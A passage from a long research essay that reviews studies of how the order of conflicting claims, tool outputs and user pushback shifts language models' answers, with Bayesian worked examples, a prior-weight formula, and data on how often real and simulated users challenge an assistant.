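Some of this recency may also be reasonable, because the second claim can read as a correction or a reply. "The answer is bank, I assume. The answer is department store, documents say" could come from a user who guessed and then looked it up. In the opposite order, the same claims could come from a user who has seen the documents and disagrees with them. The experiment doesn't show how much extra weight the second claim deserves, because the prompts include no information about how reliable the user or the documents are.

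### Text against numbers

That excuse is harder to make for *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a risk level between 0 and 1 drifts over a series of one-minute readings, and the model has to predict whether the next reading will be above or below 0.5. The model gets two sources, a list of the readings and a short summary in words without any figures. The sources point to opposite answers, and exactly one is right.

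In the simplest version, both sources cover the same minutes, and neither reads like a reply to the other. Accuracy was still generally higher when the correct source came second. Since the models were very accurate when they saw only the correct source, most of their errors came from how they weighed the two sources. Coming last helped text much more than numbers, which had a strong influence in either position. In several conditions, the larger Qwen3 models did worse than chance when the text was right and the numbers were wrong.

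A second version separates being later in time from being later in the prompt. The sources now cover different periods, and the more recent one is always right. In one example, the readings from 14:02 to 14:09 show a high and rising risk, the summary describes a low risk from 14:26 to 14:33, and the question is about 14:34. It is sensible to prefer the summary wherever it appears in the prompt, because it is more recent. The models mostly preferred the more recent source, but their accuracy was generally higher when that source also came second. Gemma 2 9B was the exception, with high accuracy in both orders. The other models used the timestamps, but the order of the text also affected their answers, even though the timestamps were enough to identify the newer source.

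Warnings about quality had less effect than timestamps. Carletti and colleagues marked one source as unreliable, either by removing half of the readings or by noting that the summary came from corrupted data. Most models lost more accuracy with these warnings than with timestamps, and order again mattered, especially for the Qwen3 models.

Order had a particularly strong effect when one source was a forecast. The prompt included a prediction for the next minute, attributed to an external tool that had analysed the same observations. This prediction was always wrong. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models and Gemma often fell almost to zero when the forecast came second, and was substantially higher when the observations came second. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were much less affected by the forecast. The forecast is the item in these prompts most like a user's "it's B", because it is a direct answer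 rather than evidence for one. Trusting it is not obviously irrational, since the prompt gave no information about the tool's accuracy, but nothing suggested that the tool was more accurate when its forecast came last.

In the simplest version, changing which letter stood for "high" and which option came first also changed Qwen3 4B's accuracy on conflicting sources by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 3 points for Gemma. This formatting effect is unlikely to have created the order effect, because "high" and "low" were correct equally often, but it could have changed the order effect's size.

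### Evidence for primacy

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. The dataset contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages that support one answer or the other. In the order test, each model read one passage that confirmed its unaided answer and one that opposed it. The models were more likely to keep their answer when the confirming passage came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability was 3.5% higher.

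Naphade gives no confidence interval for this figure, so chance is hard to rule out. In a sample of 200 questions, the size used in some of the other tests, a difference of 3.5 percentage points would be seven answers. Llama 3.1 70B was also hard to persuade in general. When it saw every passage for a question, about nine on average, it changed its answer only 12.1% of the time, which suggests its answers left little room for an order effect.

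Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured probabilities and gave intervals, but they moved one piece of evidence instead of swapping two conflicting ones. In each prompt, they listed ten biology results and asked how probable a hypothesis was, such as that a certain drug makes a gene less active in certain cancer cells. One result clearly supported the hypothesis and nine were neutral. The supporting result appeared in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, while the neutral ones stayed in the same order.

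A reasoner that ignores order would state the same probability in all four cases. Igoe and colleagues compared the first position with the average of the other three and expressed the difference in decibans. A deciban is a unit of log-odds, and ten of them multiply the odds by 10. The last column below shows what each difference would mean for a model that states 50% when the result comes later:

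| Model | First position minus later positions (decibans) | 95% interval | Probability when the result comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
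| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Qwen3 is an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the three Ibis0 models are versions of it that Igoe and colleagues trained to give accurate probabilities. The classifier outputs its probability as a number, without writing any text. Four of the five models in this family gave the result more weight when it came first. GPT-5.6-sol showed no detectable effect, and Claude Opus 5 gave the result slightly more weight when it came later. Reasoning before answering reduced the advantage of coming first by about half a deciban in both the original Qwen3 and Ibis0.

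The design also showed that, in the version of Ibis0 without reasoning, the result had about as much influence in the last position as in the first, and less in between. Swapping two items would have revealed no order effect in this model, because two items have no middle position.

Igoe and colleagues also paired a supporting result with an equally strong opposing one and presented the pair in both orders. This comes close to the missing experiment, but they averaged the two orders because they were testing whether the effect of the pair equalled the sum of the effects of its parts. The pair's effect differed from that sum by 7.54 decibans (a factor of 5.7 in the odds) for Qwen3 without reasoning, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6-sol.

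### Is a fall after weak evidence primacy?

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided transcripts of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London into pieces of evidence and had six language models play the court. The court heard the evidence in three equal batches and chose to convict or acquit after each one, instead of only at the end. In the prosecution order, the evidence most favourable to conviction came first, and the defence order was the reverse.

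When the strong evidence came first, convictions fell sharply as the weaker evidence arrived. Cheng and colleagues call this a primacy bias and suggest that the models discount weak late evidence when it conflicts with an earlier commitment. But a sharp fall is odd evidence of primacy, because a court that discounted the late evidence would stay near its first verdict, and its convictions would fall less than they should.

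An example shows what different ways of combining evidence predict. Suppose three pieces of evidence all favour guilt, with likelihood ratios of 8, 2 and 1.25, and the court starts with a credence of 0.5. The table gives its credence in guilt after each piece:

| How the court combines evidence | Strongest first | Weakest first |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds by each ratio | 0.89, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.56, 0.71, 0.95 |
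| Does the same, but gives the second piece half weight and the third a quarter | 0.89, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.56, 0.64, 0.75 |
| Averages the credences that each piece would justify alone | 0.89, 0.78, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.61, 0.70 |

The court in the second row shows primacy. It ends at 0.92 if the strongest evidence comes first and at 0.75 if it comes last, but its credence never falls, because even discounted evidence of guilt counts towards guilt. The averaging court's credence does fall, from 0.89 to 0.70, although every piece of evidence points to guilt. It ends at 0.70 in both orders, so it has no order effect. The fall therefore indicates averaging, and primacy appears as a difference between the final credences. A court that averaged but gave more weight to the early pieces would show both the fall and primacy.

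Convictions could also fall for reasons that involve no mistake. The evidence is ordered from most to least favourable to conviction, so in some trials the last pieces may favour acquittal and should reduce convictions. A weak argument for guilt can also count against it if the court assumes that prosecutors use the best evidence they have, because it suggests that they have nothing better left. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, which they call the weak evidence effect.

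Cheng and colleagues also report that the models convicted significantly more often in the prosecution order than in the defence order, even when the prompt told them to update like a Bayesian. This would show primacy if it held after the third batch, when both courts have heard all the evidence, but not after the first, when they have heard different evidence. After the first batch, GPT-5 with the Bayesian instruction convicted in 87.0% of cases in the prosecution order and 21.9% in the defence order. The test of primacy is how much of that 65-point gap remains after the third batch. The fall on its own fits averaging, or a sensible response to weaker evidence, better than it fits primacy.

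### How the experiments differ

The results don't line up with any single feature of the designs:

| What changes position | Do the items conflict? | When the model answers | Which position has more influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's claim and a document's claim | Yes, in some prompts | Once, at the end | Later |
| A text summary, a list of readings or a forecast | Yes | Once, at the end | Later, in most models |
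| Two web passages | Yes | Once, at the end | Earlier, slightly |
| One biological result among nine neutral ones | No | Once, at the end | Earlier in four models, later in two, neither in one |
| Evidence in a trial | In some trials | After each of three batches | Unclear |

Bare claims and data both produced recency, so the type of content does not explain the difference, but length might. The claims from users and documents were single sentences and the risk summaries were short, while the web passages ran to about 400 words each and the biology prompts contained ten detailed results. Both hints of primacy come from the longer prompts, but these also differed from the shorter ones in many other ways, and nobody varied length alone.

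The position of the question may also affect which claim wins. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of a word can draw only on the words before it. In the experiment with users and documents, the claims came before the question, so the model first processed them before it had processed the question. Naphade put the question first. These two experiments fit a pattern of primacy when the question comes first and recency when it comes last. The biology prompts don't fit it, because the hypothesis came after the evidence and four of the seven models still favoured the first position.

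By the time a user challenges an answer in a conversation, the model has usually given one of its own, which may influence its next answer separately from the order of the claims. None of the single-prompt experiments includes such an earlier answer, so their recency effects may not carry over to a chat of several turns.

The models also differ. Those that favored the later of two conflicting sources were mostly small open models, and the strongest of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol are much more recent, and neither changed its stated odds by more than about 6% on average when the key result moved to the front. But the evidence in that test did not conflict, so it is too early to conclude that stronger models have no order effects when people disagree.

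### Answering at each step or only at the end

In people, the direction of an order effect can depend on when the experimenter asks for a judgment. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, compared asking people to state their belief after every item with asking only after the last. They concluded that short series of simple, conflicting items tend to produce recency when people answer after every item and primacy when they answer only at the end. If the items are complex, recency is likely either way, because people find it hard to hold everything in mind and so revise their belief as they go. Very long series push judgments towards primacy, as people become less responsive to new items.

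Their belief-adjustment model describes each revision as a step from the current belief:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ (s(xₖ) − R)

Here Sₖ is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is the person's rating of the item. R is the reference point for the rating, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. The model has two versions, which use different reference points.

In the first, people rate each item as evidence for or against the statement, from −1 to 1, and R is 0. The weight of an item against the statement is proportional to the current belief, Sₖ₋₁, so it lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. The weight of an item in favour is proportional to 1 − Sₖ₋₁, so it raises a weak belief more than a strong one. Hogarth and Einhorn call this a contrast effect, and it produces recency.

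The two-option question shows how. Suppose a person starts at 0.8 for A and rates the message for A at 0.5 and the message for B at −0.5, and that both constants of proportionality are 1. The message for B then removes half of the current belief in A, and the message for A closes half of the distance to 1:

| Order of messages | Start | After the first message | After the second message |
|---|---|---|---|
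| B, then A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| A, then B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The gap between the final beliefs is 0.25, the product of the two fractions (0.5 × 0.5), whatever the starting belief. Order makes no difference when both messages favor the same side. Starting from 0.8, two messages for B that remove a half and a quarter of the current belief leave 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30 in either order. The model therefore predicts recency only when messages conflict.

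In the second version, people rate each item from 0 to 1 and compare it with their current belief, so R is Sₖ₋₁. Each step then moves the belief part of the way towards the latest rating, so the result is a weighted average. A weak item in favour of guilt will therefore lower a strong belief in guilt, as in the trial experiment. Whether early or late items count more depends on how the weights change over the series.

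In the model, people who give a judgment only at the end anchor on an early item or their prior belief, then make one adjustment for the rest. Anchoring on the first item gives it extra influence, which produces the primacy effect.

The results from language models fit this account poorly. The claims from users and documents were short and simple, and the model answered only once, so the account predicts primacy in people, but the language models showed recency. Naphade's passages were long and argumentative, which makes recency more likely in people, but the models slightly favoured the first passage. The comparison is loose, since material that is complex for a person may not be complex for a language model.

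The same mechanism also may not apply to language models. A person who judges only at the end has to rely on memory, while a model still has the full text of both claims in its input. If a model does behave differently when it has to answer after each message, this may be because its earlier answers have become part of the conversation.

None of these experiments compares the two response modes on the same evidence, and there seems to be no published test of Hogarth and Einhorn's explanation on language models. Such a test would need three versions of each conversation, all run in both orders. In the first, the model answers only at the end. In the second, it answers after every message, and its answers stay in the conversation. In the third, the experimenter asks for each intermediate answer in a separate copy of the conversation and then discards the copy. The model sees the same text before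 its final answer in the first and third versions, so that answer can differ only through random variation. Any other difference in the second version would come from the earlier requests for answers and the model's replies.

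## Do measured order effects fit either rule?

When two strangers make conflicting claims, updating by fixed likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order, while adopting each claimed probability makes the answer depend only on the last claim. Most models in the single-prompt experiments gave the later claim more weight but still used the earlier one, which matches neither rule exactly. Kawada and Kellis propose a formula that covers both rules and the range between them, and they measured its main quantity in nine models.

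### The prior-weight formula

In this formula, a message that proposes an answer has two effects on the model's log-odds. It multiplies the existing log-odds by a prior weight, w, and then adds a shift, s, towards the proposed answer:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + s

For a Bayesian, the weight w is 1 and s is the log of the likelihood ratio. A weight below 1 pulls the existing log-odds towards zero, so the model becomes less sure of its earlier belief, whichever answer the message proposes.

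Let L be the starting log-odds of A, and let two messages have shifts s₁ and s₂, positive if they favour A and negative if they favour B. After the first message, the log-odds are wL + s₁. The second message multiplies all of that by w and adds its own shift:

w(wL + s₁) + s₂ = w²L + ws₁ + s₂

In the opposite order, the result is w²L + ws₂ + s₁. Subtracting one from the other gives the order gap:

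(w − 1)(s₁ − s₂)

The starting log-odds cancel, so the gap depends only on the weight w and the difference between the two shifts. The gap is zero for every pair of messages if w is 1; otherwise, every pair with different shifts produces a gap.

In the running example, the model starts at a credence of 0.8 in A, so L is 1.39. Suppose the message for A has a shift of +1.5 and the message for B a shift of −1.5. The table shows the credence in A after each message:

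| Prior weight | A, then B | B, then A | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.82 | Complete recency |
| 0.5 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.31, 0.75 | Partial recency |
| 1 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.47, 0.80 | None |
| 1.2 | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.54, 0.85 | Primacy |

Kawada and Kellis use a Bayesian benchmark, so the comparison with Jeffrey's rule is an inference from their formula, not a result they report. With a weight of 0, the new log-odds equal s whatever they were before. On a two-option question, this is the same as a Jeffrey input in which the message for A always sets the credence in A to 0.82 and the message for B always sets it to 0.18. With a weight of 1, each message has a fixed Bayes factor. With a weight of 0.5, neither the resulting credence nor the Bayes factor is fixed. The message for A multiplies the odds by 2.2 if it comes first and by 6.7 if it comes second, while the message for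 B divides them by 9 if first and by 13 if second. Both messages have a stronger effect when they come second, as the phone call and the glimpse did in the museum example.

A weight between 0 and 1 amounts to averaging. The formula can be rewritten as

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + (1 − w) × target

where the target is s / (1 − w). With w = 0.5 and s = 1.5, the target is 3, a credence of 0.95. This is the averaging version of Hogarth and Einhorn's model, moved to the log-odds scale, and it has the same odd consequence as the averaging court. If the model already has a credence of 0.98 in A, a message in favour of A lowers it to 0.97.

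The formula matches Jeffrey's rule less closely when there are more than two options. Suppose A has twice the credence of B, and a message proposes C. A Jeffrey input that sets only the credence in C would leave A with twice the credence of B, because of rigidity. Under the formula, the message also shrinks the log-odds between A and B, though it mentions neither. With a weight of 0.5, A's credence falls to 1.4 times B's, and with a weight of 0, the two become equal.

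The effect compounds over a longer conversation. After n messages, the starting log-odds have a weight of wⁿ, and each message's shift has been multiplied by w once for every later message. With w = 0.5, three messages leave one eighth of the starting log-odds. With w above 1, the starting log-odds and early messages gain weight instead. If w is 1.2 and each message for B has a shift of −1.5, a model that starts with log-odds above 7.5 in favour of A will keep favouring A however many such messages arrive, because multiplying by w adds more to the log-odds each time than the shift subtracts.

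*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a similar model of memory, with a parameter β that is zero for exact accumulation of evidence, positive for recency and negative for primacy. If each new item multiplies the weight of the older ones by e^(−β), then a prior weight of w corresponds to β = −ln w, so a weight of 0.5 gives a β of about 0.69.

### The weights in nine models

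The main task was arithmetic, such as 4 × 28 + 15. Kawada and Kellis first measured the log-probabilities that a model gave to the correct answer, 127, and to several wrong ones, with no message in the prompt. They then showed the model one of the wrong answers, either in a sentence from the user, such as "my calculator showed 137", or as the output of a calculator tool, and measured the log-probabilities again. The model had to reply with only a number.

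To find the weight, they compared different wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model starts with log-odds, relative to the correct answer, of −2 for 137 and −6 for 157. Seeing 137 raises the log-odds of 137 to 8, and seeing 157 raises the log-odds of 157 to 6. The difference between the two answers shrinks from 4 to 2, so the weight is 0.5. The shift is then 9 for both answers, since 0.5 × (−2) + 9 = 8 and 0.5 × (−6) + 9 = 6.

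The results for the nine models were:

| Model | Weight with a user's sentence | Weight with a tool's output | Weight over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
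| Qwen3 14B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Every weight is below 1, so the formula predicts recency in all nine models. In every model, tool outputs lowered the weight more than user sentences did. The most extreme case was Gemma 4 E4B, whose final preference between the number shown and the correct answer after a tool's output did not depend on the plausibility it had assigned to that number beforehand. This looks like a Jeffrey override, in which the tool output sets the log-odds regardless of the prior.

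The weight can vary between tasks for the same model. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.64 on arithmetic but 0.17 on logic puzzles that ask for true or false values satisfying a list of conditions. Across 51 combinations of model and subject outside arithmetic, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. The nearly constant shift that Guo and colleagues found on four-option questions implies a weight close to 1. With a weight of 0.5, the shift in log odds would have been 2.2 smaller for an answer that started at a probability of 0.9 than for one that started at 0.1. Guo and colleagues tested two other models, both small, so the task may not be the only reason their result differs.

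### The test with two messages

The formula for the order gap assumes that the model updates on the second message from the log-odds it held after the first, and that it discounts those log-odds as heavily as it discounted its prior when it read the first message. Measuring a weight with only one message doesn't test either assumption. Kawada and Kellis tested them on 300 arithmetic questions per model, with two messages in each prompt, and ran each pair in both orders. Each message was a tool output or a user sentence, and the two could propose the same number or different ones.

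Their first measure is the interaction between the messages, which is the shift from both together minus the sum of the shifts each causes alone. Under the formula, each message removes a fraction 1 − w of the existing log-odds, so the second message also removes that fraction of the first message's shift. The interaction should therefore be (w − 1) times the shift from the first message alone. If w is 0.4 and the first message alone adds 10 to the log-odds, the shift from both together should be 6 less than the sum of the separate shifts.

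The other measure is the order gap. The formula predicts that it will be w − 1 times the difference between the two shifts. Both measures should therefore have the same slope, which is −1 for a complete override and 0 for likelihood-ratio updating:

| Model | Predicted slope | Slope of the interaction | Slope of the order gap | Order gap as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.59 | −0.65 | −0.43 | 73% |
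| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.53 | −0.68 | −0.39 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.44 | 94% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.08 | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.63 | −0.41 | −0.11 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.16 | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.81 | −0.43 | −0.15 | 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.83 | −0.52 | −0.26 | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.91 | −0.39 | −0.08 | 9% |

All nine order slopes are negative, so the later message had more influence in every model. The standard errors are 0.004 or less, which rules out chance. Neither rule fits in its pure form, since every slope clearly differs from both 0 and −1.

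For most of these models, the formula correctly predicts the direction of the order gap but not its size. Its predicted sizes are close for the Llama models, especially Llama 3.3 70B, but the order gaps in the Gemma and Qwen models are less than a third of the predicted size. The difference between the two shifts also explains 65% to 73% of the variation in the order gap among the Llama models, compared with 11% to 39% among the others.

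The shifts in the running example are +1.5 and −1.5. If the two final log-odds are centred on the starting value, a slope of −0.44 gives a credence in A of 0.67 when the message for B comes last and 0.89 when the message for A comes last. Qwen3 32B's slope of −0.08 gives 0.78 and 0.82, while its predicted slope of −0.91 would have given 0.51 and 0.94.

Gemma 4 E4B is the hardest model to explain under the Jeffrey reading. After one tool output, its answer did not depend on its prior at all, but its order effect is among the smallest. If each message had overridden everything before it, the order effect would have been the largest.

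Part of the mismatch may arise because Kawada and Kellis made the prediction with one weight per model, roughly the average of its weights for tool outputs and user sentences, although the two differ. If the first message has weight w₁ and the second w₂, the log-odds after both are w₁w₂L + w₂s₁ + s₂, and the order gap becomes (1 − w₁)s₂ − (1 − w₂)s₁. Suppose a user's sentence favours A with a weight of 0.6, a tool's output favours B with a weight of 0.2, and both shifts are 1.5 in size. The credence in A is then 0.26 if the tool comes last and 0.68 if the user does. But using separate weights can't explain order gaps as small as those in the Gemma and Qwen models. In the one-message prompts on the same 300 questions, these models had weights of 0.50 or below even for user sentences, which discount the earlier log-odds less than tool outputs do, so the slopes should have been −0.50 or steeper.

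The weights also changed with the sample. Qwen3 32B's weight was 0.38 over the full set of arithmetic prompts but only 0.09 on these 300 questions, which used one format for each type of message. A weight that varies this much is hard to use as a constant in a prediction.

### Discounting the prior once or every time

A different rule fits the Gemma and Qwen results better. Under this rule, a reasoner discounts its own starting log-odds once, when someone else first offers an answer, and counts every message in full. After two messages, its log-odds are wL + s₁ + s₂ in either order. After one message, this rule and the formula both give wL + s, so one-message results can't distinguish them.

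The interaction test can't tell the two apart either. Take a reasoner that halves its starting log-odds once and adds 6 for each message. The first row below is a fairly plausible wrong answer and the second a very implausible one:

| Starting log-odds | After one message | After two messages | Shift from one message | Shift from two messages | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 11 | 7 | 13 | −1 |
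| −10 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 17 | −5 |

The interaction becomes more negative as the first shift grows, even though the second message counts in full and order makes no difference. The interaction is negative because adding the two separate shifts counts the discount on the prior twice. A negative slope therefore doesn't show that the second message reduces the weight of the first.

Kawada and Kellis have more evidence for their assumption. The log-odds after the first message explained 39% to 74% of the variation in the change caused by the second message, while the log-odds before any message explained at most 5%. But this relation can also arise without any discount. When two messages conflict, the second doesn't propose the number that the first made more likely, so that number gains less from the second message anyway.

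The order gap is the better test because a single discount on the prior cannot produce it. Its slope implies that the earlier message had between 56% and 92% of the weight of the later one. In Llama 3.3 70B, the earlier message had a weight of 56% and the model's prior had a weight of 53% after one message, so one weight describes both. In Qwen3 32B, the figures were 92% and 9%. The two messages counted almost equally, which is close to likelihood-ratio updating, but a single message came close to overriding the prior.

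A language model also has no obvious need to work through the messages one at a time, since it can look back at the whole prompt when it answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested this in a model trained to make recommendations like a Bayesian. The experiment restricted which parts of the conversation the model could draw on for its fifth recommendation. Accuracy fell by 16% when the model could use all the earlier options and feedback directly. It fell by 28% when each recommendation could use only the feedback just before it, so that earlier evidence had to be carried forward step by step. The trained model therefore seems to form its estimate from all the evidence at once. The task was different, but the result suggests that "the state left by the first message" may describe a model's outputs but not how it computes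 them.

### Could a coherent reading explain the weights?

Bayes' theorem never discounts the prior, but the prior weight that Kawada and Kellis estimate could fall below 1 without the model making an error. They compare different wrong answers to the same question, which assumes that a Bayesian would shift each of them by the same amount. That is true only if the source's mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong answers.

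Suppose a model gives 127 a credence of 0.5, 137 a credence of 0.4 and 138 a credence of 0.1. A source is right 70% of the time, and when it is wrong, it gives each wrong answer in proportion to the model's credence in that answer. If the answer is 127, the source says 137 with probability 0.24 and 138 with probability 0.06. A report of 137 therefore favours 137 over 127 by a factor of 0.7 / 0.24 ≈ 2.9, while a report of 138 favours 138 over 127 by a factor of 0.7 / 0.06 ≈ 11.7. The report of 138 is stronger evidence because the source would rarely say 138 by mistake.

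Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.8 × 2.9 = 2.3 for 137 and 0.2 × 11.7 = 2.3 for 138. The model's initial preference for 137 has disappeared, so the estimated weight is 0, although every step follows Bayes' theorem. If the source's mistakes were evenly spread, the estimate would be 1. An estimate between 0 and 1 would fit a source whose mistakes partly resemble the model's own.

This explanation also accounts for why showing a model one number raised the probability of other numbers near it, sometimes including the correct answer. That is reasonable if sources often make small errors, because a report of 137 is then some evidence for 127.

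But the explanation does not easily account for the difference between tools and users. A calculator's errors should resemble a language model's mistakes less than a person's do, so we would expect a coherent model to keep more of its prior after a tool's output, but all nine models kept less. The three wordings within each type of message gave weights within 0.1 of each other, so it also made little difference whether the user cited a calculator or just stated a belief.

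Another defence is that the models' starting log-odds should be discounted. For each question where a model had a typical wrong answer, Kawada and Kellis compared the log-probabilities of that answer and the correct one. Depending on the model, the wrong answer was more probable on 77% to 96% of these questions, with a median lead of 2.9 to 9.6 in log-odds, a factor of 18 to about 15,000. These figures exaggerate the problem because the questions are ones the models tend to get wrong. Even so, a reasoner that knew its quick guesses were this overconfident would be right to discount them. It would do so only once, though, which fits the Gemma and Qwen models better than the Llamas.

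Differences in the mistakes two sources tend to make don't explain why order changes the model's answer. If the sources are independent given the correct answer, their likelihoods have the same product in either order. A single correction for overconfidence doesn't explain the effect either, because it also gives the same result in both orders.

### Could dependence between the sources explain the recency?

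A second message that agrees with the first should add less if the two sources are not independent, as when a tool and a user both rely on the same faulty calculator. This could account for some of the negative interaction, and models do largely discount a message that repeats an earlier one word for word. But a shared calculator gives no reason to favour the later message, because whichever message comes second is less informative than it would be alone, and the two together provide the same evidence in either order.

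Order also doesn't matter to a Bayesian who doubts the source, as with the user of unknown accuracy who claimed B, B and A. Li and colleagues work out how a Bayesian should treat a stated probability when the source may be wrong. Suppose someone says that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and there is an 80% chance that they are right. If they are wrong, every rate of heads is equally likely. After four heads in four tosses, the chance that they are right rises to 93%. After one head and three tails, it falls to 7%, so the Bayesian gives the statement little weight. The Bayesian would reach the same conclusion if the tosses came before the statement, so this isn't a recency effect, though it can look like one when the statement comes first.

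Favoring the later message is coherent only if it responds to the earlier one. A user who writes "I believe the answer is 137" after a tool has returned 138 may have noticed an error in the tool's output. A tool's output that follows a user's guess may be a check of that guess. In both cases, the later message deserves extra weight, and the measured slopes would fit a model that treats later messages partly as corrections and partly as separate reports.

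The experiment can't rule out this reading, because the prompts didn't state how reliable the messages were or establish that their sources were independent and their order random. In the prompts with one message, a user's sentence appears in the same turn as the question, while a tool's output appears in a later turn, after a call to the tool. If the prompts with two messages kept these formats, changing the order may also have changed who appeared to be replying to whom. But this reading can't justify how every model weighted the messages. The models saw the same kinds of prompt, yet the Llamas discounted the earlier message by 39% to 44% and two of the other models by only 8%. If the later message was a correction, those two models gave it too little extra weight, and if it was not, the Llamas gave it too much.

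The size of the shifts is harder to justify than the order gap. A model can be nearly unaffected by order and still give each message far too much weight. The median shift ranged from 7.3 for one model with a user's sentence to 35.5 for another with a tool's output. If there are 1,000 possible answers and the source's mistakes are spread evenly, a shift of 7.3 is right for a source that is accurate 60% of the time. A shift of 35.5 would be right only for a source that makes about one mistake in 2.6 trillion reports.

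### How far the result extends

The two-message test covers only arithmetic questions that a model answers correctly between about 10% and 90% of the time without help. The models are open-weight, have at most 70 billion parameters, and had to answer immediately. A current assistant that can work out 4 × 28 + 15 before replying would have much less reason to rely on either message. The test also measures the log-odds of the final answer, and the same models often adopted answers that they rejected when asked to check them.

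The pattern also does not carry over to every prompt with several pieces of evidence. If each new item multiplied the weight of everything before it by even 0.9, the first result in a list of ten would keep only 39% of its effect by the end, compared with 100% for the last. Igoe and colleagues found nothing like this when they moved one biology result through a list of nine neutral ones, even in a model from the Qwen3 family, which had shown recency in arithmetic. The neutral results did not propose competing answers, and a model may discount earlier material only when a new message proposes its own answer. A single prior weight applied to every new piece of text cannot describe both the arithmetic and the biology experiments.

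## How should repeated challenges move a model, and how do they?

A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives no answer of their own, so the formula for the value of a report does not apply. But the question is still evidence against the model's answer if users ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Its likelihood ratio is the rate after wrong answers divided by the rate after right ones. These rates have to come from real conversations, because in scripted experiments the experimenter challenges right and wrong answers alike.

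### What one challenge is worth

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The study picked out conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had just taken a clear stance on it. In 868 of them the assistant challenged the position, and in 953 it endorsed it. One language model then labelled whether the user's next message was pushback, which included questions such as "are you sure?", and a language model also judged whether the assistant's stance was correct. Huang ran the same conversations with a language model, GPT-6 Luna, playing the user. Among users who replied, the rates of pushback were:

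| Who pushes back | Assistant's stance correct | Assistant's stance incorrect | Likelihood ratio against the stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.23 |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.69 |
| Simulated users, after a challenge | 21.1% | 48.8% | 2.31 |
| Simulated users, after an endorsement | 16.2% | 58.1% | 3.59 |

Real users who have just been told they are wrong push back almost as often when the assistant is right as when it is mistaken, so their pushback is only weak evidence that the assistant is wrong. Users rarely push back when the assistant agrees with them, but when they do, it is somewhat stronger evidence. A reply without pushback is even weaker evidence in the assistant's favour. After a challenge, it supports the assistant's stance by 80.7 to 76.2, a likelihood ratio of 1.06.

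The simulated user behaved more like a fact-checker than a person with an opinion. In 10 of the 20 conversations where it disputed an endorsement, it corrected the claim it was supposed to hold, which no real user did. Many sycophancy tests use simulated users, and a model that learned from this one how much weight to give pushback would give too much weight to real people's doubts.

These ratios are rough. Huang did not plan the split by correctness in advance, and two judges who labelled correctness agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled a sample of the challenges, real users had pushed back on 11 of 80 correct challenges and 17 of 64 incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.93 (95% interval about 1 to 3.8). The simulated user's ratio on the same labels was 1.95, so the gap between real and simulated users after a challenge may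 depend a lot on who judges correctness. "Incorrect" also often meant that the assistant had objected or refused without good reason, rather than made a factual error.

The data behind these figures do not separate kinds of pushback, though a bare "are you sure?" is probably weaker evidence of an error than a message that points out a specific mistake.

A model's credence may also already account for part of the ratio. If users push back more on hard questions, where assistants are more often wrong, some of the 1.23 or 1.69 reflects only the difficulty of the question. A model that has lowered its credence to 0.8 because the question is hard should not lower it again for the same reason. The update should use a ratio that compares right and wrong answers to which the model gives equal credence, but nobody seems to have measured that.

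### How many challenges should change an answer?

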